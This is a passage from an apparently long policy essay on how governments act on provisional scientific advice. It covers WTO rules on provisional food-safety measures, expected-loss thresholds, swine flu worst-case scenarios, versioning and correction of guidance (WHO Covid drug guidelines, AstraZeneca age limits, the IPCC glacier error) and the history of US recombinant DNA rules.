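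His diagnosis fits the later experiments on confident advice, but it may understate the faults in how officials and advisers worked together. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone (2005), in *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance*, argue that Southwood's group did not recommend a wider ban on offal because its members thought the agriculture ministry would not accept one. The modellers who hesitated to study lockdown in 2020 made a similar guess about what ministers would accept. Adding a percentage and a confidence rating to the word "remote" would not have restored a recommendation that the scientists had already decided to leave out.

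## Acting on advice that may change

A minister who knows how likely a harm is, and how sure the experts are, still has to decide what to do before the experts revise their view. One option is a provisional measure, a rule that a government adopts on incomplete evidence and must later review. Trade lawyers have argued about such measures since the 1990s, because a country that bans a foreign food on safety grounds may really want to protect its own farmers.

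### Provisional measures in trade and food law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on the measures countries take against unsafe food, animal diseases and plant pests. Members must normally base these measures on a scientific assessment of the risk, but Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional ones. In a 2003 dispute about apples, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade cases, listed four conditions:

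- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases its measure on the pertinent information it has.
- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A country must meet all four. It can therefore adopt a measure lawfully and break the rules later by neglecting the research or the review.

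Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It required three inspections a year of each exporting orchard and refused fruit from any orchard with the disease in a 500-metre zone around it. Studies and practical experience of fire blight went back about 200 years, and good evidence indicated that the risk from ripe, healthy-looking apples was negligible. Japan argued that some uncertainty remained. The Appellate Body replied that the exception depends on insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient if nobody can make an adequate risk assessment from it, which may be the case even after many studies if they have produced no reliable answer. Prevost (2005) calls this condition the "trigger" for the exception. It seems sensible, because scientists can nearly always find something uncertain, so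 if uncertainty were enough, a country could keep any restriction for ever.

Evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient. In a 2008 appeal over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the WTO's judges rejected a lower panel's view that this requires a "critical mass" of new evidence. They accepted that new findings from a respected source could be enough if those findings cast doubt on the earlier conclusions.

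In an older dispute, Japan required separate tests of its quarantine treatment for each variety of fruit. In October 1998, a WTO panel ruled against this requirement for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts. On appeal, the judges agreed that Japan had neither looked for evidence that the varieties differed nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable period, although the agreement was only about four years old. They set no fixed limit because the time a country needs depends on how hard the missing information is to get, and in this case it was fairly easy. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, raised the case of a country that was right to adopt a provisional measure but then refuses to do the research. Striking the measure down may expose people to a risk that nobody has assessed, but leaving it in place would weaken the duty to do research.

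South Korea kept restrictions on some Japanese fish after Japan had lifted the restrictions they were copied from. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan restricted the sale of some fish from the affected areas, and Korea banned the same products. Japan lifted its restrictions on Pacific cod and Alaska pollock between October 2012 and February 2015, once inspections showed that radioactive caesium stayed below the legal limit, but Korea kept its bans. In September 2013, soon after news reports of undisclosed leaks of contaminated water, Korea also banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. When a WTO panel asked which documents recorded the Korean regulators' scientific judgement, Korea listed more than 70 but did not explain how any of them recorded it.

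The panel ruled for Japan in 2018, but the Appellate Body overturned most of the ruling in April 2019. *Fishy SPS Measures?* explains that the Appellate Body found only that the panel had not fully considered the level of protection Korea wanted, and did not find Korea's measures lawful. Eight years after the accident, nobody had settled whether the evidence still justified the restrictions. South Korea's government said they would "remain unchanged", Aju Daily reported.

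EU food law has a similar exception in Article 7 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002). Authorities may adopt provisional measures if they have assessed the available information and found a possible harm to health, but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable period. Britain kept nearly the same wording in its version of the *General Food Law* after Brexit.

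Japan's argument about apples would have fitted the EU clause better, since persistent uncertainty is enough to satisfy it. But the EU clause does not assign anyone to look for the missing evidence, while the WTO clause requires the country that adopted the measure to do so. Someone drafting a new law could reasonably take the proportionality test from the EU and the research duty from the WTO.

### A threshold for acting

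Neither clause specifies how probable a harm must be before a government should act. As a starting point, suppose a temporary measure costs 10 and would avert a harm of 100, measured in the same units. If the harm has a probability *p* of happening without the measure, acting averts an expected loss of 100*p*. This is more than the cost when *p* is above 10/100, or 10 per cent.

If advisers put the probability at 20 per cent, the measure averts an expected loss of 20 for a cost of 10, so the minister should act. If new advice then lowers the probability to 5 per cent, the measure averts an expected loss of only 5, and the minister should lift it if most of the cost is still to come. Money already spent doesn't count, because it can't be recovered. If only 2 of the 10 were left to spend and the whole harm were still possible, the measure would be worth continuing. Either way, the original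 decision was right on the advice available at the time.

The threshold also determines which disagreements among experts matter. If their estimates range from 15 to 40 per cent, the minister can act before they agree. If the estimates range from 5 to 20 per cent, better evidence could change the decision and is worth paying for. If the measure would avert only half the harm, the threshold doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.

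In the discussion so far, the minister chooses only once. A provisional measure allows a second choice later, which is especially valuable when the harm is irreversible. For example, a country may be able to keep out a plant pest but unable to get rid of it once it arrives. Suppose an import ban would last ten weeks, cost 1 a week, and work only if it started now. The probability of harm is 8 per cent, just below the threshold. A study due in a week has a one-in-five chance of raising that probability to 20 per cent, and will otherwise lower it to 5 per cent.

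| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8% of 100 = 8 |
| Ban imports for all ten weeks | 10 |
| Ban imports for a week, then follow the new advice | 1 + (0.2 × 9) + (0.8 × 5) = 6.8 |

The short ban is the best choice even though the probability is below 10 per cent, but only if the minister can lift it after a week. If she can't, she has to choose between an expected loss of 8 and a certain loss of 10, and should leave imports alone.

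Ending a measure can be politically hard. In South Korea, fishermen and environmental groups called for the ban on Japanese fish to continue. Some may have been worried about radiation and others about competition, but a minister who lifted the ban would have faced opposition from both. Officials also know that people will blame them if harm follows the end of a restriction, but will rarely blame them for keeping one too long.

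The calculation also adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. A total of 10 could mean a small nuisance for the whole country or ruin for a few fishing villages. The Cabinet Office accepted in March 2026 that measures against an epidemic can cause lost income, job insecurity and gaps in education, and promised that future policy options would include ways to reduce unequal effects. It declined to make formal assessments of the effects on children a legal requirement, because it feared they would become "a mechanical recitation of points". Compensation is often more useful than another assessment, and it gives the people who lose most a reason to comply.

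### Reasonable worst-case scenarios

A reasonable worst-case scenario describes a severe but plausible outcome so that hospitals and emergency services can prepare for it. It leaves out the most extreme possibilities, and the people who write it usually expect a milder outcome than the one it describes.

On 16 July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, England's chief medical officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, briefed journalists on a scenario in which 65,000 people in the UK could die. Officials had given a range, and the press picked the highest figure. About 30 people had died by the time of the briefing, and the total was 460 when the pandemic ended the following April, according to *Swine flu*, a PharmaTimes report on a parliamentary inquiry. The MPs concluded that the 65,000 figure had been useful to the health service but had led to sensationalised reporting.

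Much the same happened in the United States that August. Scientific American's *More than half of U.S. may get H1N1 this fall and winter* reported that the president's science advisers had published a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 deaths, which they called "not a prediction". They repeated this caveat many times, once in large capitals. CJR's *Media hypes swine flu report* (2009) still found several outlets' coverage overly alarming and singled out *USA Today*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated about 12,000 deaths, according to Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths*. The same article said the virus was less mild than many people came to believe, because it killed more young people than ordinary flu does.

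People evidently still read a scenario as a forecast after being told repeatedly that it isn't one. Publishing a forecast beside it, with the likelihood of each, would probably help more than repeating the warning. A minister also needs those likelihoods, because a scenario of 65,000 deaths cannot be used in the threshold calculation without a probability.

Scenarios also go out of date. Laurance pointed out in *Let down by the reality of swine flu* that the British worst case for swine flu had fallen to 1,000 deaths within months. A hospital still planning for the July figure would have kept beds empty for patients who were no longer expected.

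### Triggers, expiry dates and written replies

Ministers can change course more easily if they have agreed in advance what would make them do so. They can tie the change to something officials can observe, as Japan did when it lifted fishing restrictions after caesium levels had stayed below the limit of 100 becquerels per kilogram. Korea adopted the same limit for its food but did not lift its bans when the Japanese fish met it.

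Germany wrote triggers into law in April 2021. A district had to impose restrictions, including a night curfew, if its seven-day total of new Covid-19 cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. It could lift them after five working days below that level. This took the decision away from local politicians who might have hesitated. But vaccines then made an infection much less likely to put someone in hospital, so case numbers became a poorer guide to the danger. In September Germany made hospital admissions its main indicator instead. Governments therefore need to review triggers as well as the measures they set off.

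The 2021 German law also expired at the end of June. An expiry date requires ministers to argue for keeping a measure, whereas under a review clause its opponents usually have to argue for ending it. Baroness Hallett recommended that emergency regulations a British government introduces before Parliament has approved them should typically expire within two months, and that ministers should report to Parliament every two months on their use of emergency powers. The Cabinet Office replied that both "can be useful mechanisms" but left the choice to the government of the day.

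Renewal can become routine. In September 2020 the House of Commons renewed the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act by 330 votes to 24. Members of parliament need up-to-date advice when they vote to test a measure properly, so the advisers' review should come shortly before the measure expires.

Ministers could also be required to answer advice in writing, as they already are on climate policy. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the UK government must reply each year to the Climate Change Committee's progress report, and must publish its reasons if it sets an emissions limit different from the one the committee recommended. The government also replied in writing to each UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendation addressed to it, about four months after the inquiry's report, and the inquiry undertook in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* to monitor what the government does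 about them. In an emergency, a single page within a few days would be enough. It should give the date of the advice, what ministers accepted, what else they weighed and what evidence would change their minds.

A reply like that would make it difficult for politicians to claim that they only "follow the science", as if evidence alone could settle a policy. According to *Core government decision making and political governance*, a blog post on the Inquiry's hearings, the epidemic modeller John Edmunds thought politicians used the phrase to hide behind scientists when making tough decisions. The phrase does particular harm when the advice is provisional, because ministers who have presented a policy as the only one science allows can hardly change it without suggesting that the scientists were wrong.

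### Objections to acting early

Governments that act early will sometimes spend a lot of money on threats that come to little. The UK devoted more than £1 billion to swine flu, and Laurance asked how officials would explain this if the virus turned out not to be very dangerous. They could reply that a false alarm does not show the decision was wrong. A minister who acts whenever the probability of harm is just over 10 per cent will find about nine times in ten that the harm would not have happened even without action, but the harm prevented in the tenth case will justify the spending on all ten. This defence is only credible if somebody wrote down the probability beforehand. Governments should also take into account that people may stop listening after several false alarms.

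For the same reason, waiting can look wiser than it was. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four UK governments took a risk in the second half of 2021. The consequences would have been "disastrous" if the vaccines had worked less well or the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong rule of precaution gives no guidance when acting and waiting both carry risks, as they do in the evidence dilemma. His objection is right about the slogan "better safe than sorry". The threshold calculation avoids it in principle because it includes the cost of the measure, but that cost may be as uncertain as the harm when nobody has tried the measure before. If the true cost is 30 rather than 10, the minister should wait until the probability passes 30 per cent.

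Early action can also prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed, and critics will then call it unnecessary. Sometimes they'll be right, and it can be very hard to tell when. Officials can reduce this problem by starting or ending a measure at different times in different places and comparing the results, although people in the places that wait may object to being used as a comparison.

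The hardest objection to answer is that temporary measures often do not end. Expiry dates and triggers help, but a later government can renew the measure or ignore the trigger. In the plant pest example, acting at 8 per cent was justified only because the minister could lift the ban a week later. A government with a poor record of ending temporary measures should therefore wait for a higher probability before starting another.

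## Dating, revising and withdrawing advice

A minister must know that advice has changed before she can lift a restriction in response. Advisers usually announce new advice, but the old text stays on websites, in printed leaflets and in other people's reports, where it can look as authoritative as when it was new.

### Labels, versions and archives

Every statement needs a publication date, and often also an evidence cut-off, the date when the experts stopped collecting evidence. The cut-off comes some time before publication, and it helps readers work out whether the experts had seen a particular study. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that worked on explaining risks to the public, gave both dates when it updated its charts on the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. Its *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) came out on 6 May and used reports of clots up to 28 April.

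Australia's vaccine committee, the Australian Technical Advisory Group on Immunisation (ATAGI), was less consistent with dates. Its *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm from COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) has 29 June on the cover but 28 June or 18 June on several inside pages. Someone with a copy of only one page could easily have thought that there were several editions.

A version number removes that doubt. The Australian Government (2021) labelled a patient leaflet on the same vaccine "Version 3.3" and listed the two things it had changed, the advice on headaches and the rates of clotting, so a doctor who knew the previous version needed to read only those parts.

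Experts should also print the date of their next review, or a date when the advice lapses unless renewed. The September 2022 edition of WHO's guideline on Covid-19 drugs, *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022), was due to expire after two years unless WHO updated it. Announcing a review that changes nothing also helps, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the experts have checked their advice or forgotten it. On 7 July 2021, ATAGI (2021) confirmed in its weekly bulletin that its AstraZeneca advice of 17 June still stood.

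Old versions should stay readable, because nobody can judge a decision made in December 2020 without the advice available then. The web page for the August 2025 edition of WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* lists 14 earlier versions as "now outdated", with a date and link for each. The old versions should also carry a warning themselves, since many people reach them from a search engine. The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) has a notice that its April charts "are no longer current", because infections had fallen and the regulator had new data. The centre withdrew the charts in this way before it had replacements, which was better than leaving them up unmarked. But the notice contains only a promise of an update, with no mention of the one that followed in May.

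Health Desk, a service that answered questions about Covid-19, put a warning on explainers more than 90 days old. A warning triggered by age alone doesn't depend on anyone remembering to add it. But it is crude, because an explanation of how vaccines work may still be sound after years, while an estimate of infections in March 2020 was out of date within a week or two.

### How a living guideline works

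A living guideline is a recommendation that a panel continuously reviews and reissues in numbered versions as evidence arrives. WHO published the first version of its living guideline on Covid-19 drugs in September 2020, with help from the medical journal *The BMJ* and MAGIC, a non-profit that specialises in guidelines.

Researchers first had to keep track of the trials of Covid-19 treatments. There were more than 2,800 by November 2020, according to *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Rochwerg, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2020), and more than 5,000 by September 2022. Many were too small to change how patients were treated. A standing WHO committee decided when there was enough new evidence on a drug to justify the guideline panel's time.

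Analysts then added the new trials to a network meta-analysis, which pools many trials and can compare two drugs never tested against each other if each has been compared with the same thing, such as usual care. The panel used the GRADE scale to assess for itself how certain the results were.

For its first advice on remdesivir, an antiviral drug given by infusion, the panel had 24 experts and four people who had survived Covid-19. They aimed for consensus but agreed on voting rules before the discussion began, so nobody could adjust the rules to suit the result. A simple majority would decide whether to recommend for or against the drug, and a strong recommendation would need 80 per cent.

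WHO then published the new version on its website, in *The BMJ*, and on an online platform. The main trial behind the remdesivir advice, SOLIDARITY, released its results on 15 October 2020, and the advice followed five weeks later, on 20 November. That is fast for a medical guideline, but it would have been too slow for the modellers estimating the doubling time that March.

### Remdesivir, 2020 to 2023

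| Version and date | Advice on remdesivir | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, November 2020 | Conditionally against, for all hospital patients | Four trials with 7,333 patients |
| 10, April 2022 | Conditionally for, in non-severe illness with the highest risk of hospital admission | Five trials with 2,709 patients, one of which supplied the result on admissions |
| 12, September 2022 | Conditionally for in severe illness, conditionally against in critical illness | New trial data on hospital patients |
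| 14, November 2023 | Against, in non-severe illness with a moderate or low risk of admission | New estimates of risk and a new threshold for a worthwhile benefit |

In November 2020 many countries were already using remdesivir, and several guidelines recommended it for severely ill patients. Rochwerg and colleagues found no good evidence that it prevented deaths, kept people off ventilators or shortened their illness. They added that this did not prove the drug useless, but they thought that people who wanted to use a new and expensive drug should have to show that it worked. They also saw signs in the data that patients who were not critically ill might benefit, but judged these too weak to act on.

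The April 2022 version covered people who were not in hospital, and the panel recommended remdesivir only for those at highest risk of admission. In the one trial that supplied the result on admissions, the drug cut the odds of going into hospital by about three-quarters. For someone with a 10 per cent risk, that lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:36, a risk of 2.7 per cent, so treating 1,000 such people would prevent about 73 admissions. The panel had decided that most patients would want the drug if it prevented at least 60 admissions per 1,000 people treated. For people with a 2 per cent risk, the same proportional reduction in odds would prevent only about 15.

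In September 2022 the hint from 2020 turned out to be right, at least for severely ill patients. Final results from SOLIDARITY showed a 17 per cent lower risk of death or of needing a ventilator among patients already receiving oxygen, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication. WHO's panel called the benefits modest. Some patients had probably missed a useful drug in the meantime. New evidence superseded the November 2020 advice, but the advice was not a mistake, because promising results in one subgroup often disappear in later trials. It was also conditional, which left doctors room to disagree.

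In the same version, WHO reversed its conditional recommendations for two antibody treatments, this time because the virus had changed. The earlier trial results had been correct for earlier variants, but laboratory tests now showed that both treatments worked much less well against the variants in circulation.

The fourteenth version of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) introduced another reason for changing advice, which was a change in the panel's judgement. This version appeared in November 2023 but keeps the citation year of the first. It lowered the threshold for a worthwhile benefit from 60 to 15 admissions prevented per 1,000 patients. The panel had found no research on what patients themselves would consider worthwhile. It explained that fewer people were now going into hospital, the drugs were easier to get and doctors were more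 confident that they were safe. A reader who looked only for new trials could not have understood the change.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine and age

In spring 2021 regulators linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to a rare and sometimes fatal disorder involving blood clots and a low platelet count. The disorder seemed more common in younger adults, who were also less likely to become seriously ill with Covid-19, so vaccine committees began to set age limits.

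| Country | First age advice in 2021 | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 29 March: stop using it in people under 55 | 23 April: people aged 30 and over may choose it |
| UK | 7 April: offer people under 30 another vaccine | 7 May: extend this to people under 40 |
| Australia | 8 April: prefer the Pfizer vaccine for people under 50 | 17 June: extend this to people under 60 |

Within three months Canada had lowered its age limit by 25 years, while Britain and Australia had each raised theirs by ten. Each committee had to weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of catching Covid-19, which varied greatly between countries, so their advice could differ without any of them having misread the evidence.

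Australia changed its advice for people in their fifties in June, but Britain never did. The Winton Centre's figures from April and ATAGI's from June are fairly easy to compare, because ATAGI adapted its method from the Winton Centre. Both bodies assumed that the vaccine prevented 80 per cent of intensive-care admissions and counted the benefit over 16 weeks.

| Infection rate assumed | Intensive-care admissions prevented per 100,000 people aged 50–59 | Clotting cases caused | Admissions prevented per clotting case |
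|---|---|---|---|
| UK in March 2021 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 26 |
| Australia's first wave | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Second wave in the state of Victoria | 6.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Europe in January 2021 | 28 | 2.7 | 10 |

ATAGI based its age limit on the low infection rate of Australia's first wave because Australia had very few infections at the time. At that rate, the vaccine caused about two clotting cases for every intensive-care admission it prevented, whereas at the British rate it prevented about 26 admissions for every clotting case.

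The unfavourable result depended on Australia's higher estimate of clotting as well as its low infection rate. The Australian estimate was almost seven times the British one. With the British estimate, the vaccine would have prevented 3.5 admissions per clotting case even at Australia's lowest infection rate. Part of the difference probably came from timing, since the British figures stopped at 31 March, when doctors were only beginning to recognise the disorder. ATAGI also thought that Australia's surveillance might be finding more cases in older people than other countries did.

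Falling infections are also consistent with Britain's change of advice in May. The Winton Centre estimated new infections at about 2 per 10,000 people a day in March and 0.6 by the end of April. For people in their thirties, that fall would have reduced the number of intensive-care admissions prevented by the vaccine from 2.7 per 100,000 to about 0.8. The April estimate of clotting cases in that age group was also about 0.8 per 100,000. Canada changed its advice in the opposite direction while its third wave was growing.

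ATAGI could also have used its table to set a trigger for changing its advice. Linear interpolation between the table's two lower infection rates shows the benefits and harms for people in their fifties balancing at roughly 90 infections per 100,000 people over 16 weeks, about three times the rate of the first wave. On 24 July, during an outbreak in Sydney, ATAGI urged all adults there to consider any available vaccine, including AstraZeneca. The committee had already written in June that the benefits outweighed the risks for all adults if infections rose to the medium level, but many Australians must have seen the July advice as another reversal.

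The comparison behind the age limit is open to criticism because it weighs every clotting case against an intensive-care admission, when only about a quarter of the Australian clotting cases had needed intensive care. A quarter of 2.7 clotting cases is about 0.7, half the 1.4 admissions that the vaccine would have prevented at the lowest infection rate. The share needing intensive care may be higher for people in their fifties, because the disorder tended to be more severe in younger patients. The vaccine's benefit also continues after 16 weeks, while most of the clotting risk comes with the first dose. The best argument for the age limit was that Pfizer did not carry this risk, but that helped only people who could get Pfizer soon. The Winton Centre had pointed out in April that anyone who waited for another vaccine could catch Covid-19 in the meantime.

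### The Himalayan glacier error

The vaccine committees changed their advice because infections and evidence had changed, but the IPCC had to deal with a statement that was wrong when it was published. Its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The claim did not come from peer-reviewed research, and no realistic amount of warming could have melted such large glaciers that quickly.

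The error should not have survived the review, because the next sentence contradicted it by predicting that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist who reviewed the second draft, noticed this and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear," according to Scientific American. Another reviewer also questioned the passage, The Hindu reported, but six experts had read the first draft without criticising it. The authors left the sentence in, and Harold Shapiro, an economist who led an outside review of the IPCC in 2010, suspected that the number of comments had overwhelmed them.

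On 20 January 2010 the IPCC's leaders admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and expressed regret. But their statement (IPCC, 2010) did not quote the false sentence, mention 2035 or give a better estimate. Readers had to use a footnote to find the passage. Shapiro's review also criticised the IPCC for taking more than a month to respond, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths.

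The IPCC had no agreed procedure for handling suspected errors in its reports until its member governments adopted one in May 2011. Under the protocol (IPCC, 2011), anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the scientists now in charge of that part of the IPCC's work. They decide whether to act and consult the chapter's original authors. If everyone agrees there is an error, the authors write a correction and the IPCC posts it online. If the authors deny the error, a small group that includes outsiders examines the passage. If necessary, a committee of at least three experts who had no part in writing the passage then reviews it. If the dispute is still unresolved, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum", which records that a problem was raised but not settled.

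This procedure rightly prevents the original authors from blocking a complaint by themselves, and it requires the people handling the complaint to check whether the error also affects the summary that governments read. But it is slow, because the deadlines for appointing the two review groups and receiving their answers add up to eight months for a disputed error. Explaining a correction is also optional, which is odd after an episode in which the IPCC explained its error so incompletely.

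The protocol applies only to errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. New research has to wait for the next report, which may be years away. IPCC (2024) keeps the same limit. The limit stops people from using the complaints process to reopen arguments about the science. But a body that advises on an epidemic also needs a quick way to replace outdated advice, and it should label these updates differently from corrections of errors.

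### How revisions fail

A silent edit is a change made to a text without an announcement. On 24 August 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention silently edited its website to say that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after close contact with someone who had Covid-19. Journalists and doctors had to work out what had changed and who had wanted it. The agency reversed the change on 18 September. Even if the new advice had been right, people would have had good reason to distrust it. Revisions published without reasons, such as the reissued SPI-M-O statement of July 2020, also invite distrust, though less of it.

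Outdated pages are harder to prevent because the experts often do not control them. In 2025 the NHS's *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* still presented the November 2020 advice against remdesivir as "the latest version". In 2026 Oxford University's research archive had the same wording in its record of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*. Both pages reproduced a summary that was accurate when Rochwerg and colleagues wrote it. Authors can avoid this by giving a text's number and date, which stay accurate when copied, instead of calling it "the latest".

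*The BMJ* made the problem worse by giving all 14 versions the same citation. A doctor who cites the 2020 article could mean the advice against remdesivir or the advice for it. Rochwerg and colleagues asked readers to include the update number when citing it, but their "update 1" was WHO's version 2. The journal handled the end of the series better. In the abstract of the last version, *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)* (2020), it labels this the "final version" in *The BMJ* and refers readers to WHO for later ones.

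Advisers can also update too often. WHO issued five versions of its drug guideline in 2022 alone, each changing the advice for particular drugs and groups of patients. Few doctors can have read them all, and even science journalists got confused. Cosmos, an Australian magazine, wrongly reported that the fourteenth version advised against the antiviral Paxlovid for patients at high risk of hospital admission, for whom the panel still recommended it.

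The UK government's page of SAGE evidence has almost 80 entries in its update log, many of which record only that officials had added a few papers. Officials also warned subscribers that they might be notified when a paper had only been converted to a more accessible format. Someone who receives dozens of such messages will probably stop opening them, and may then miss an important one. An advisory body could send alerts only for changes that should affect what readers do, and list the rest monthly.

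## Recombinant DNA and bird flu: early restrictions later lifted

WHO may have updated its Covid-19 drug guideline too often. By contrast, the first US safety rules for genetic engineering hardly changed for two and a half years, even though it was clear within six months that they needed revising.

The rules covered recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which then copied it. They mostly used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species common in the human gut, and some worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease.

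### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists at a 1973 conference took this worry to the National Academy of Sciences. A committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, responded with a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. It acknowledged that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

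They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee within three months. Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

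In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They still had little data. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether the new DNA would help them survive. But scientists now had the prospect of using specially weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. These bacteria were still being developed, but they were expected to provide a second barrier if physical containment failed.

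The participants agreed that most of the research should go ahead under four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene for minimal risks to sealed, air-locked rooms for high ones. They put off a few experiments. They made clear that all this was provisional. They called their risk categories "interim assignments", wanted protection to be strictest at the start, and proposed annual workshops to reassess the dangers.

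### Guidelines without a way to revise them

The new committee first met immediately after Asilomar and spent most of 1975 turning the agreement into detailed rules. When its chairman telephoned NIH that December to say the work was finished, the director, Donald Fredrickson, said he wanted a public hearing. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. It promised to revise them frequently but did not set out a procedure for revision.

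In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson admits that this was a mistake. He also thought the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted more widely, especially with infection specialists, who understood better how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic.

The committee began revising the rules in January 1977. That June, a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria, and in September the committee proposed a complete rewrite. NIH then held a public hearing and further meetings with experts on viruses and plant diseases. The health department reviewed the draft, held its own hearing and received 170 letters. The new rules took effect in January 1979.

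| Date | Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Pause on two types of experiment | A plausible way for harm to occur, but few data |
| February 1975 | Most research resumes under containment | Still few data, but weakened bacteria in development |
| June 1976 | NIH issues guidelines | Much the same |
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt, lighter containment for others | Evidence that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic |
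| January 1980 | Lighter containment for more work with that strain | The same evidence, and mostly reassuring results from NIH's own risk tests |

The 1980 change mattered a good deal, because about 80 per cent of studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

Politics also slowed the revision. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and several towns held hearings on whether to restrict it themselves. Opponents filed two lawsuits against NIH in May 1977. Because NIH had no agreed procedure for revising the rules, critics could accuse it of weakening them to please scientists. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a procedure did more damage than the strictness of the first rules, because it made any proposal to change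 them look like a breach of a fixed code.

One of the lawsuits tried to stop an experiment that NIH had designed to measure the risk, but the court refused to block it in March 1978. Fredrickson later wrote that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were. Any provisional restriction on research can have this effect, so whoever writes one needs to decide early who may do the studies that could justify lifting it, and under what safeguards.

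The 1979 guidelines included a procedure for revising them, and for abolishing them once nobody needed them. NIH then changed them about every three months. By 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to committees at universities and other research institutions.

Britain, by contrast, had kept written rules to a minimum from the start, and a central advisory group adapted them case by case. Walters observes that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, so the American delay may have done less harm than it appears, even though the British approach seems better suited to a fast-moving science.

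### Public members and the committee's later role

Asilomar's critics objected more to who had made its rules and which questions had been left out than to the rules themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to start and end the pause. The organisers had kept biological weapons and altering human genes off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists reserved the problem for themselves by treating it as one of laboratory safety, which shut out wider questions about how society should use the technology. Walters, who admires the meeting, concedes that it was semi-private and had a narrow invitation list.

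The organisers' best defence is that 150 people could not have settled the ethics of altering human genes in three and a half days, and laboratories needed rules soon. This seems fair for a first meeting, provided someone else then takes up the omitted questions. But it is a poor excuse for leaving out infection specialists, who studied the very question the scientists had chosen to discuss.

Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, broadened the advisory committee in December 1978. He took the power to appoint its members away from NIH's director and added 14 people, six of whom were not biologists. Non-scientists then made up about a third of the committee, and Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later chaired it. According to the National Library of Medicine, several scientists, including Berg, protested because they feared that laypeople would not understand the science.

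The broader committee relaxed the rules much faster than the scientists had managed to before 1979, although by then it had better evidence and a procedure for using it. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and Thornton instead kept relaxing the rules but retained the committee, partly to reassure the public.

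In the mid-1980s the committee began to review proposals to treat patients by transferring genes into their cells, a subject that Asilomar had avoided. Its discussions were public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates US medicines, assessed the same trials in private. In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval of the trials to the FDA (Federal Register, 1996). After the American Society for Microbiology and others objected, NIH gave up its power to approve trials but kept the committee to discuss new kinds of treatment in public. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews too, renamed the committee and broadened its remit to cover emerging biotechnologies.

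### The biosecurity board and two bird flu papers

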